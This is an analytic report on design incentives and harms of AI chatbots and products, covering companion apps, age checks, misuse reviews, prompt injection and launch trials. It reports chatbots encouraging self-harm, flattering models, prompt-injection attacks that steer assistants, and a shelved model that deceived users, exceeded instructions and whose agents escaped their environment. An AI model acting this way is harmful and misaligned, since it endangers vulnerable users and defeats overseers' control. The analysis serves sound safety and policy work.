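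In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no age check, although the company said it excluded minors. These findings concern data and age, and don't establish that Replika damaged anyone's mental health.

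In early 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from its app Replika. Users wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized", and *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a Harvard working paper that found that the share of mental health posts on the app's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. That share is still tiny, and forum posts are a crude measure. But withdrawing an intimate feature can hurt the people it attracted, so an operator should decide before launching one how it would withdraw it.

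### Character.AI

Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in 2021. It let people talk to millions of characters, most of them created by users. It came to handle 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, according to a figure Fang and colleagues cite. Google licensed the technology in 2024 and rehired the founders.

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. Other families brought similar cases. In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It described these as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers' (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle the Florida case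 and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Kentucky sued the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state alleges that the company told parents the service was safe for minors while its age checks were easy to bypass. It also alleges that one child mentioned suicide more than 50 times without anyone alerting the parents or connecting the child with help.

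In October 2026 the state's attorney general released passages that had been blacked out in the public version of the complaint. The passages, as reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026), describe chatbots in 2025 insulting a user who was worried about their weight and telling them to starve, and encouraging another who was thinking of self-harm. In March 2025 a user had emailed the company's help centre about a bot's abusive replies. The complaint says that some of the users involved were children, but doesn't give their ages. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour. That fits the company's statement that it has added safeguards, but it can't show what happened in 2025. These remain allegations. If the email is genuine, it matters more than the worst of the messages, because it would show that someone had told the company about the abuse.

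Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs in its filing. Any argument that uses the case to prove that harmful design bankrupts companies is incomplete without both explanations. BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reports that Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

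Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company was seeking to sell or license substantially everything it owned. That included users' conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the auction, set for 1 December, covered chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, and that a $10 million bid came from a company formed the day before, with no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Character.AI bot posing as a therapist had promised a tester that everything would stay "just between you and me".

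An operator deciding on memory should assume that it may one day lose control of what it stores. After a sale, the new owner may not keep the company's privacy promises, but it can't acquire conversations that the company has already deleted.

### Meta

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a bot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

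Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, whereas much of the Kentucky complaint is disputed. Meta said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document doesn't show how often Meta's bots behaved this way.

Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Meta could have made both changes at any time, but they came after the press had seen the rules.

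### OpenAI

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. The people most attached to GPT-4o therefore had to pay to keep a model that OpenAI itself had called too flattering. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share is hundreds of thousands of people.

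In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. He said verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI then postponed the plan repeatedly. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, reports that the plan had no launch date and that the old restrictions still applied.

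OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens first, on 18 August 2026. Its software estimates each user's age and automatically moves those it estimates to be 13 to 17 into this version, which has tighter limits on sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists other features, including letting parents block access during certain hours, alerting parents in some high-risk situations, and barring the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user.

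ChatGPT for Teens did badly in early tests. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Business Insider reporter who posed as a 15-year-old and got the chatbot to write a school essay after slight resistance. OpenAI answered that the feature was "just rolling out". A homework test is weak evidence about safety, but in October the non-profit Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Common Sense Media's conclusion that the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

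Elgan argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. He is right about some features, since adults gain little from a chatbot that hints it has feelings. But a novelist or nurse may need frank answers about violence or overdoses, so the operator has to justify each restriction separately.

### The argument from adult autonomy

The case for offering romantic and sexual chat to adults rests on five premises:

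1. Adults may decide what to read, say and imagine in private, even at some risk to themselves.
2. People who choose an AI lover know what they are choosing.
3. They can stop when they want to.
4. If the choice turns out badly, the cost falls mainly on them.
5. The operator can keep children out.

The case for letting adults choose these features is strong. Societies that let adults buy erotic novels and whisky can't easily object to a private conversation with software, and refusing to offer it would hurt people whose illness, disability or isolation leaves them few alternatives. But adults' right to choose doesn't oblige any particular company to supply the product.

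The second premise is only partly true. Most users know that they are talking to software, but few can predict how attached they will become. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points out of 100, so using the product can itself change how well people understand what they chose.

The third premise holds for most people but fails for a minority. In the same trial, 45% came to both like and want the AI more, which looks like ordinary enjoyment, and others lost interest. But 23% wanted it more while liking it less, and "they can always stop" is a poor answer for them.

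The fourth premise is roughly right for a single adult living alone, but it is weaker for someone with a partner or children, because the family may lose that person's time and attention.

Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let adults have erotic conversations, but it doesn't justify designs that try to keep them from leaving. A user who types goodbye has decided to leave, and a companion that tries to change their mind is working against that decision.

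### Testing the safeguards

Age checks address only the fifth premise, and how well they do so depends on their error rates. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. Then 10,000 minors get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the teen one. Making the software stricter would reduce the number of minors who get the adult version but increase the number of adults who get the teen one.

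An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by using two checks. An age estimate is good enough to decide who gets the cautious version by default, since an adult can appeal. Sexual content should require proof of age, such as an identity document, because an error there exposes a child to it. Collecting the document creates a privacy risk, so the operator should keep only the result of the check and delete the document.

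Opt-in settings support the second premise if people choose calmly and decide on each feature separately. An operator could ask separately about sexual content, a romantic persona, long-term memory and messages the product sends first, and never ask during an emotional conversation. But RTM, the gambler in the Sky Betting case, had also clicked the consent buttons. Someone who opts in during January may be far more attached by June, so the setting should lapse every few months unless the user renews it.

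Limits on time and money address the third premise, but only if they are enforced, since slots players who were only shown their time and losses were no better at stopping. Users should have to wait before they can raise a limit. The limit should also cover total use per week, because a cap on each session leaves people free to start another. The operator needs an exception for emergencies, since cutting off a suicidal user could do more harm than an extra hour of use. The chatbot should then stay available while it helps the person reach a human.

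### Letting people bar themselves in advance

Gamblers have a stronger tool for restricting their own future behaviour. In Great Britain, anyone can register free with GAMSTOP, a national self-exclusion scheme that blocks them from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early. The Gambling Commission has required all online operators to take part since 2020, and more than half a million people have registered. The scheme doesn't cover unlicensed sites, and it protects only people who recognise their problem and sign up.

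A chatbot operator could offer something similar without waiting for a national scheme. The user would choose a feature to turn off, such as romance or messages the chatbot sends first, and how long it stays off, even if they later ask for it back. The ordinary assistant would keep working, because people would be less likely to sign up if they lost a tool they use for their job.

Self-exclusion would feel different in a companion app than in gambling, because the user may feel they are ending a relationship rather than giving up a way of losing money. The reaction to Replika's changes suggests that a sudden end can hurt. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, 44% of participants spent extra time to say goodbye to their AI. An operator could let people choose an end date, save the conversations they value and have a last chat, as long as the companion doesn't use it to plead with them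 to stay.

The larger weakness is that someone who bars themselves from one companion can download another within a minute. GAMSTOP solves this for online gambling with a shared register, but a leaked register of people who had barred themselves from romantic AI companions could seriously harm them. Until companies have a safe way to share such a register, each can enforce self-exclusion only on its own product.

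Offering the bar would also test whether people can stop when they want to, as screen-time limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The operator could offer it to a random half of its heavy users, record how many sign up, and compare the two groups' sleep and loneliness three months later.

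## Testing whether outsiders can abuse a feature

Commercial pressure can lead to designs that harm users, such as a farewell message that pleads with them to stay. The same pressure can lead to exploitable designs, which can harm the operator or people who have never opened the product. Limits, delays and identity checks make some people give up before they finish, so an A/B test usually favours the version without them, which is also easier to abuse.

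Suppose an image generator imposes a ten-second check before each picture. Someone who makes three pictures loses half a minute, while someone who makes 5,000 loses almost 14 hours. Small obstacles therefore mainly slow people who abuse a feature in bulk, unless they use a script to do the waiting for them. A cap on what each use can achieve, such as a maximum stake, is harder to get around. Usage figures don't help the operator notice abuse, because 5,000 pictures made to harass a classmate raise them as much as 5,000 birthday cards.

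### Bets on a single pitch

Some in-play bets are easy to fix because one player controls the result. In baseball, a pitcher can decide alone whether the next pitch is a ball. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, with rigging pitches for bettors who allegedly won more than $400,000. The prosecutors allege that Ortiz received $5,000 for one pitch in June 2025 and that Clase received $5,000 for arranging it. Both players pleaded not guilty.

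The day after the indictment became public, Major League Baseball announced that bookmakers with more than 98% of the American market would cap bets on individual pitches at $200 and keep them out of parlays. At standard odds, a winning $200 bet earns about $182, so a fixer would need 55 winning bets to recover the $10,000 allegedly paid for one pitch. That many accounts betting on the same pitch would be easy to spot. The parlay rule matters as much as the cap, because a $200 parlay on four rigged pitches would otherwise pay about $2,650.

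The cap presumably costs bookmakers little, since few people want to bet more than $200 on one pitch for fun. The bookmakers could have introduced it when they launched the bets.

### Loans and bonuses

In 2019 customers of Robinhood's paid plan, which lends money for investing, found that the app overstated their funds when they sold options on shares bought partly with a loan. Robinhood counted the cash they received for the options, ignored the obligation they took on in return, and lent against the total.

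In a simplified version, a customer with $2,000 borrows $2,000, buys $4,000 of shares and sells an option on them for $3,000. The app treats the $3,000 as the customer's own money and lends against it again. If each round multiplies the apparent funds by 1.5, the app credits the customer with about $115,000 after ten rounds. One user reported on Reddit taking a position of about $1 million with a $4,000 deposit. Robinhood called the cases isolated and fixed the flaw that November.

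This was an accounting error, and there is no sign that anyone removed a check to raise usage. But the app approved each loan instantly, so customers could repeat the trick in quick succession. A second limit that compared each customer's total position with the money they had paid in would have stopped them, even though nobody at Robinhood knew about the flaw.

Sign-up bonuses attract more organised abuse. In early 2026, federal prosecutors in Connecticut charged two men with using about 3,000 stolen identities to collect new-customer offers from FanDuel and other gambling sites. The alleged total was about $3 million, or around $1,000 per identity. Stricter identity checks would make this harder but would also lose some of the real customers the bonuses were meant to attract.

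### Grok's image editing on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. People could ask Grok in a public post to change a stranger's picture, and the account would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

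*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, compares the newspaper's own estimate with one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives more detail on the center's estimate.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
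|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days from 31 December | Eleven days from 29 December |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Method | AI models classified 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | Statistical estimate from a random 20,000 |
| Sexualised images | 1.8 million, of women | About 3 million, of anyone |
| Sexualised images of children | No estimate | About 23,000 |

In the nine days before Musk's posts, Grok had posted 311,762 images, so output rose about fourteenfold. The two estimates nearly agree for women alone, because the Center's figure was almost two million. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its three million must include some legal pictures, and perhaps some that people made of themselves. Its figure for children rests on 101 pictures in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. *Grok is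 a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a firmer claim than the method supports.

On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over the past few days had been the highest in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and nobody outside X can say how much of the traffic they caused. A Washington Post investigation, republished by The Nightly as *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reports that Musk had repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings. Dodds's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* reports that former employees blame the scandal on Musk's push into sexual content. Their account is an allegation, but it is consistent with Vergnolle's report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three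 people for most of 2025.

X changed the feature in stages:

- **Early January.** An X spokesperson said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported.
- **8 January.** X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism points out that those who paid could still undress people, and that the web version remained free.
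- **14 January.** X announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too.
- **Later in January.** Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

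Limiting the tool to paying users had some merit, because a payment card identifies the person behind an account, which deters some abusers. But it also meant that X earned money from the abuse that continued. The Nation (2026) noted that the tool was now part of an $8 monthly subscription, and quoted a British activist who called this "the monetization of abuse." The restriction of 14 January was much better targeted, because it blocked the harmful edit for everyone. People could still remove a stranger from a holiday photo, so X could have launched the tool with that rule and lost almost no legitimate use.

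Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were among the first countries to investigate, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations in January. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its case in October, and the Commission had not announced an outcome by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

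Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the new ban, since existing EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle is right that leaving Grok out defeats the purpose of the reports, because even a careful review can't reveal the dangers of a feature it doesn't cover.

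### Binance's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account:

- **June.** An engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
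- **September.** Another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a company that didn't exist and downloaded a "coding test" containing malware.
- **20 October.** The attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October.** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency, and then they moved on to others.

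Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", the habit of letting AI write software, because the first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But a tampered copy of any popular program would have worked just as well for the attackers, and Binance caught the first engineer's infection.

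The security executive Ori Segal takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission were all classic techniques, and that "none of it required a model". The only new element, he says, was that the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers.

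Segal's account fits the published sequence better. The tool helped the attackers at one step, nine days before the theft, and they used stolen credentials for the rest. Binance didn't explain in its published account what the tool did on 20 October, so outsiders can't tell whether the attackers tricked the model or used an employee's access to it. They might have reached the same computers without the tool.

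The case still bears on deployment incentives. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, co-chief executive Yi He said in November that Binance had loosened some staff permissions during its AI push and would tighten them again. The article doesn't connect those permissions to the theft, and no other outlet seems to have reported the remark. If the report is accurate, Binance relaxed its access limits to get more out of AI, much as a consumer app drops a check to increase sign-ups.

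### Why companies release assistants that attackers can steer

An assistant that reads emails or web pages will sometimes read text written by an attacker. If that text contains instructions, the assistant may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The harm is at worst a bad summary if the assistant can only summarise, but it can be serious if the assistant can also send messages or spend money.

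The labs have been fairly open about this. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved. Anthropic tested its browser assistant before a trial with 1,000 users in August 2025, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By that November, the rate was about 1% for a newer model on a different test, and Anthropic wrote that this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, if 100,000 assistants read a malicious page, it would take over about 1,000 of them.

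Companies release these products anyway because customers want assistants that can both read and act. An assistant that can't open email is safe but can't organise a trip, and one that asks permission at every step is hardly faster than doing the job by hand. Early release is also defensible because a small trial reveals attacks that testers miss, which was Anthropic's stated reason for running one. That argument supports a trial with 1,000 volunteers much better than a launch to millions of people who have never heard of prompt injection.

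Other limits work even if the model is fooled. In October 2025 Meta advised developers to let an agent do at most two of three things without human supervision: read untrusted text, reach private data, and change something or send messages. The advice is sound, but an assistant that answers email needs all three, so the rule most restricts the features that sell best.

In August 2026 Binance began letting AI agents trade on customers' accounts with no built-in loss limit, only limits that customers could set themselves, according to an AI-written summary, the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). A default cap would protect customers who never open the settings, and those who wanted a higher one could raise it in a minute.

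### A misuse review

Before launch, a reviewer can ask six questions about a feature:

1. **Who could gain from misusing it?** The answer should include people who want to hurt someone, since most of Grok's abusers earned nothing.
2. **How much is at stake?** For a pitch bet this is the largest payout, and for an assistant it is everything its permissions can reach.
3. **What is the cheapest abuse?** The reviewer should look for the least effort that works, because most abusers have little skill. On X it was one sentence.
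4. **Who would be hurt?** People who don't use the product can't change its settings or cancel a subscription, so they need more protection.
5. **Which limit would stop it?** The limit should restrict the harmful act itself wherever possible, and apply to every version of the product.
6. **What would the limit cost in use?** An A/B test can measure this, provided the operator counts legitimate uses separately.

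Birthday Voice is a hypothetical app feature. A user uploads ten seconds of a friend's speech, and the app sends a greeting in that friend's voice. People send a million greetings a month, and each greeting earns the operator 2 cents from advertising, for a total of $20,000 a month.

Fraudsters could imitate the voice of a relative in trouble and take whatever the family can transfer in a hurry, say $5,000. The easiest way to do this needs only a clip from social media. The fraud would hurt the relative who pays and the person whose voice is copied, and perhaps neither has the app. If one greeting in 10,000 is a fraud attempt and one attempt in 20 succeeds, victims lose $25,000 a month, more than the feature earns.

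The reviewer then compares possible limits, using guesses that testing should replace.

| Limit | Greetings lost | Fraud prevented | Revenue lost | Victims' losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers only | 60% | 50% | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| Ten greetings a day per account | 1% | 20% | $200 | $5,000 |
| A spoken notice that AI made the voice | 5% | 70% | $1,000 | $17,500 |
| The friend must first read out a random sentence | 30% | 90% | $6,000 | $22,500 |

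The spoken notice is the obvious limit to add first. Adding the random sentence would then cost another $5,700 and prevent another $6,750 of losses, if the two limits work independently. The net benefit is only $1,050, but the sentence also gives the friend a say in whether anyone copies their voice, and that is reason enough to require it. The subscription limit does worst, though a manager might like it because it brings in subscribers. The A/B test would show that the best protection reduced greetings by 30%, but it would not show any of the victims' losses.

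The rate of fraud is the least certain number here, because abuse can spread quickly once people see that it works. The operator can improve the estimate by paying outsiders to attack the feature before launch and recording how long they take to succeed. After launch, it should inspect a random sample every day. If the Center's proportions held from the start, a random sample of 1,000 of Grok's pictures would have included about 650 sexualised ones, including about five of children, so one day's sample would have given X enough evidence to switch the feature off.

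## Making the launch decision and keeping to it under competition

The harm from Grok's image editor was public, but the harm from the way a chatbot talks to users is mostly private and rare, so the people deciding on a launch usually have to compare a measured increase in use with a guess about harm. The operator can make that comparison fairer by deciding how to weigh the two before anyone has a trial result to defend.

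### A launch procedure

Suppose an operator wants to give its chatbot a warmer default personality. It could take the decision in eight steps:

1. **State the expected benefit and harm.** The manager proposing the change writes down what it should achieve, such as raising the share of users who return on a given day from 40% to 42%. The manager also names the main harm to expect, here unhealthy attachment, and the largest increase the operator would accept.
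2. **Choose the harm metrics.** At least one should count the harm itself, such as the share of users whose conversations show signs of attachment. Others can track more common warning signs, such as people who say goodbye and then keep writing.
3. **Name who can refuse.** This should be one person outside the product team, whose refusal stands unless the chief executive overrules it in writing.
4. **Run the trial.** The rarest harm should determine the number of users, and the plan should say which result would end the trial early.
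5. **Look separately at heavy and vulnerable users.** Analysts should sort people by their use before the trial. If the new version turns light users into heavy ones, sorting them afterwards would compare different kinds of people.
6. **Decide.** The product head and the person with the veto compare the results with the limits from the first step. A trial too small to rule out an unacceptable harm doesn't count as a pass.
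7. **Watch after release.** The operator keeps a random 1% of users on the old version for at least six months and continues to track the harm metrics in both groups.
8. **Set the conditions for withdrawal.** Before release, the operator records which result would make it withdraw the version, who gives the order, which older version returns, and how to tell users who have grown attached.

OpenAI already did some of this in early 2025. By its own account, it put the GPT-4o update through automated tests, hands-on testing, safety tests and then an A/B test on a small number of users. But the A/B test measured thumbs up and down, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns, all of which show how much people like or use a model. The company also had tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used them mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The GPT-4o case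 also showed that a trial has to cover all the changes in an update together.

### How many users a trial needs

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment gives a realistic starting point. Suppose the warmer personality raises this to 0.18%. The number of users needed in each group to detect the change is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

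Here *p*₁ is the share of affected users on the old version and *p*₂ the share on the new one. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The 1.96 limits false alarms, in either direction, to 5% of trials when the versions are equally harmful. The 0.84 adds enough margin for the trial to detect a real change 80% of the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

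With *p*₁ = 0.0015 and *p*₂ = 0.0018, the answer is about 287,000 users in each group.

| What the trial should detect | Old version | New version | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return | 40% | 42% | 9,500 |
| Attachment, all users | 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |
| The same, if the software also wrongly flags 0.5% of unaffected users | 0.65% | 0.68% | 1.16 million |
| Attachment among heavy users, if they face ten times the risk | 1.5% | 1.8% | 28,300 |

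A trial with 10,000 people in each group would therefore probably show the gain in daily return, but it would detect the harm only about 8% of the time. On average, 15 people would be affected on the old version and 18 on the new one, and chance alone typically moves that difference by about six people.

The product team could then truthfully report that it found no significant increase in harm. But if the trial produced those 15 and 18 cases, the usual 95% range for the change would run from a fall of 0.08 percentage points to a rise of 0.14, which is consistent with the harm nearly doubling. A launch report should give the top of that range, because it is the largest increase the trial didn't rule out.

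Large operators can run a bigger trial. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so two groups of 287,000 would have included fewer than one user in a thousand. The new version would harm about 86 additional people in the trial, compared with 240,000 if it were released to everyone at once. A companion app with 100,000 users can't run a trial that size, so it needs to rely on other companies' evidence and stricter rules about what it releases.

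### Other ways to find rare harm

Enrolling mostly heavy users reduces the number of people needed, as the table shows, but it can miss harm to light users.

A longer trial helps if the harm reaches new people each month, but it adds no new cases if the harm stays with the same people. If the old version harmed another 0.15% of users every month and the new one another 0.18%, six months would bring the totals to 0.9% and 1.08%. About 47,500 users in each group would then be enough to detect the difference. During a longer trial, however, the people harmed most may delete the app and disappear from the data, and a competitor may launch first.

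Pooling combines the results of similar tests. Ten trials of warmer wording, each with 30,000 users per group, give 300,000 users per group in total. The pooled result can show whether warmer wording tends to increase attachment, but it can't show that the latest version is safe, because that version may be much worse than the other nine.

Keeping 1% of users on the old version after release gives a large operator plenty of data. For ChatGPT in 2025, that would have been 8 million people. But by the time the harm becomes visible, everyone else already has the new version. The old version may also be a poor standard for comparison, as the flattering GG would have been.

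Testing with simulated users exposes no real person to harm, and testers can make those users as vulnerable as they like. The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT with OpenAI tested GPT-5 in simulated mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the lab found it significantly better than the old model, but that it still responded poorly to feelings of addiction to chatbots. A simulation includes only the weaknesses its designers thought of, and it can't show what months of use do to someone.

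Experts can notice faults that nobody has measured. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But experts can't tell from reading conversations how many people a fault will affect. An operator can make the experts' judgement more useful by asking them for a prediction that a trial could check, such as "more people will keep writing after they say goodbye".

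### Why a rival's launch changes the decision

An operator may follow the whole procedure and then abandon it when a competitor ships first. For example, two companies, A and B, might each earn $100 million a year from a restrained chatbot. Either could ship a more engaging version, which would take $40 million from a rival that still offers the restrained one but cost $20 million in computing, complaints and lost trust. The table gives annual profits in millions of dollars.

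| | B stays restrained | B ships the engaging version |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays restrained** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 120 |
| **A ships the engaging version** | A 120, B 60 | A 80, B 80 |

If B stays restrained, A earns $120 million by shipping the engaging version and $100 million by staying restrained too. If B ships it, A earns $80 million by doing the same and $60 million by staying restrained. A gains $20 million by shipping it in either case, and so does B, so both ship it and each earns $80 million instead of $100 million. Their gains in users cancel out, but the costs remain. The table also leaves out the harm to users, so the actual result is worse.

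Several things could change the outcome:

- **Users who leave.** If people tire of the engaging version and it takes only $15 million from a restrained rival, each company loses $5 million by shipping it, whatever the other does. Facebook's clickbait experiment followed this pattern, but the loss took far longer to appear than a typical test lasts.
- **Liability.** Expected compensation and fines of more than $20 million would wipe out the gain.
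- **Shared rules.** A rule against the engaging version restores both companies to $100 million, provided that someone can detect violations and that the rule also binds new competitors.
- **Customers who pay for restraint.** If schools, parents and employers bring each restrained company an extra $25 million, restraint earns 125 instead of 120 when the rival is restrained, and 85 instead of 80 when it isn't.

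Companies also face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays restrained until the other stops. Abandoning restraint earns an extra $20 million in the first year but loses $20 million in every later year, so it doesn't pay for a company that values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. This deterrent works only if each company can see what the other has done. A rival may notice an advertisement within an hour but take months to suspect a change in the signals that train a model.

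### Code Orange

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all OpenAI employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

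This looks much like company A's position after it chose restraint. OpenAI had released a less validating model in August, and by October the head of the product saw it as a competitive weakness. That same month, Altman announced the plan for erotic conversations, and customers gained a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

The evidence doesn't show that restraint caused the pressure, though. Turley's message, as reported, gives no figure for users lost to warmer rival chatbots, and competitors were also releasing more capable models. OpenAI could have pursued the 5% goal by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. That October, it also released an update that it said helped the model recognise users in distress. No public evidence shows that staff weakened a safeguard to reach the goal.

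The goal was still badly designed if it had no matching limit on harm. A rise in daily return from 40% to 42% is a relative increase of 5%, so a trial with about 9,500 users in each group could show a team that it was on course to meet the goal, but would almost certainly miss the increase in attachment. A better goal would be 5% more daily users with no increase in the share who show signs of attachment. It would also require a trial large enough to check both.

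### The release OpenAI shelved

A year later OpenAI held back a model, although competition had hardly eased. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

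After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let deception block a launch, and in this case it kept that promise. This is the best public evidence that a lab can reject a more capable product close to its release date.

OpenAI's decision to wait is weaker evidence about engagement. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions alarms the business customers who pay for it, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait. The company was also under scrutiny. Its agents had escaped their intended environment that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. Unhealthy attachment in a small minority of users rarely attracts this much scrutiny.

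The delay may also have done OpenAI little harm. The company had released GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more models later that month, a pace Gangwar calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

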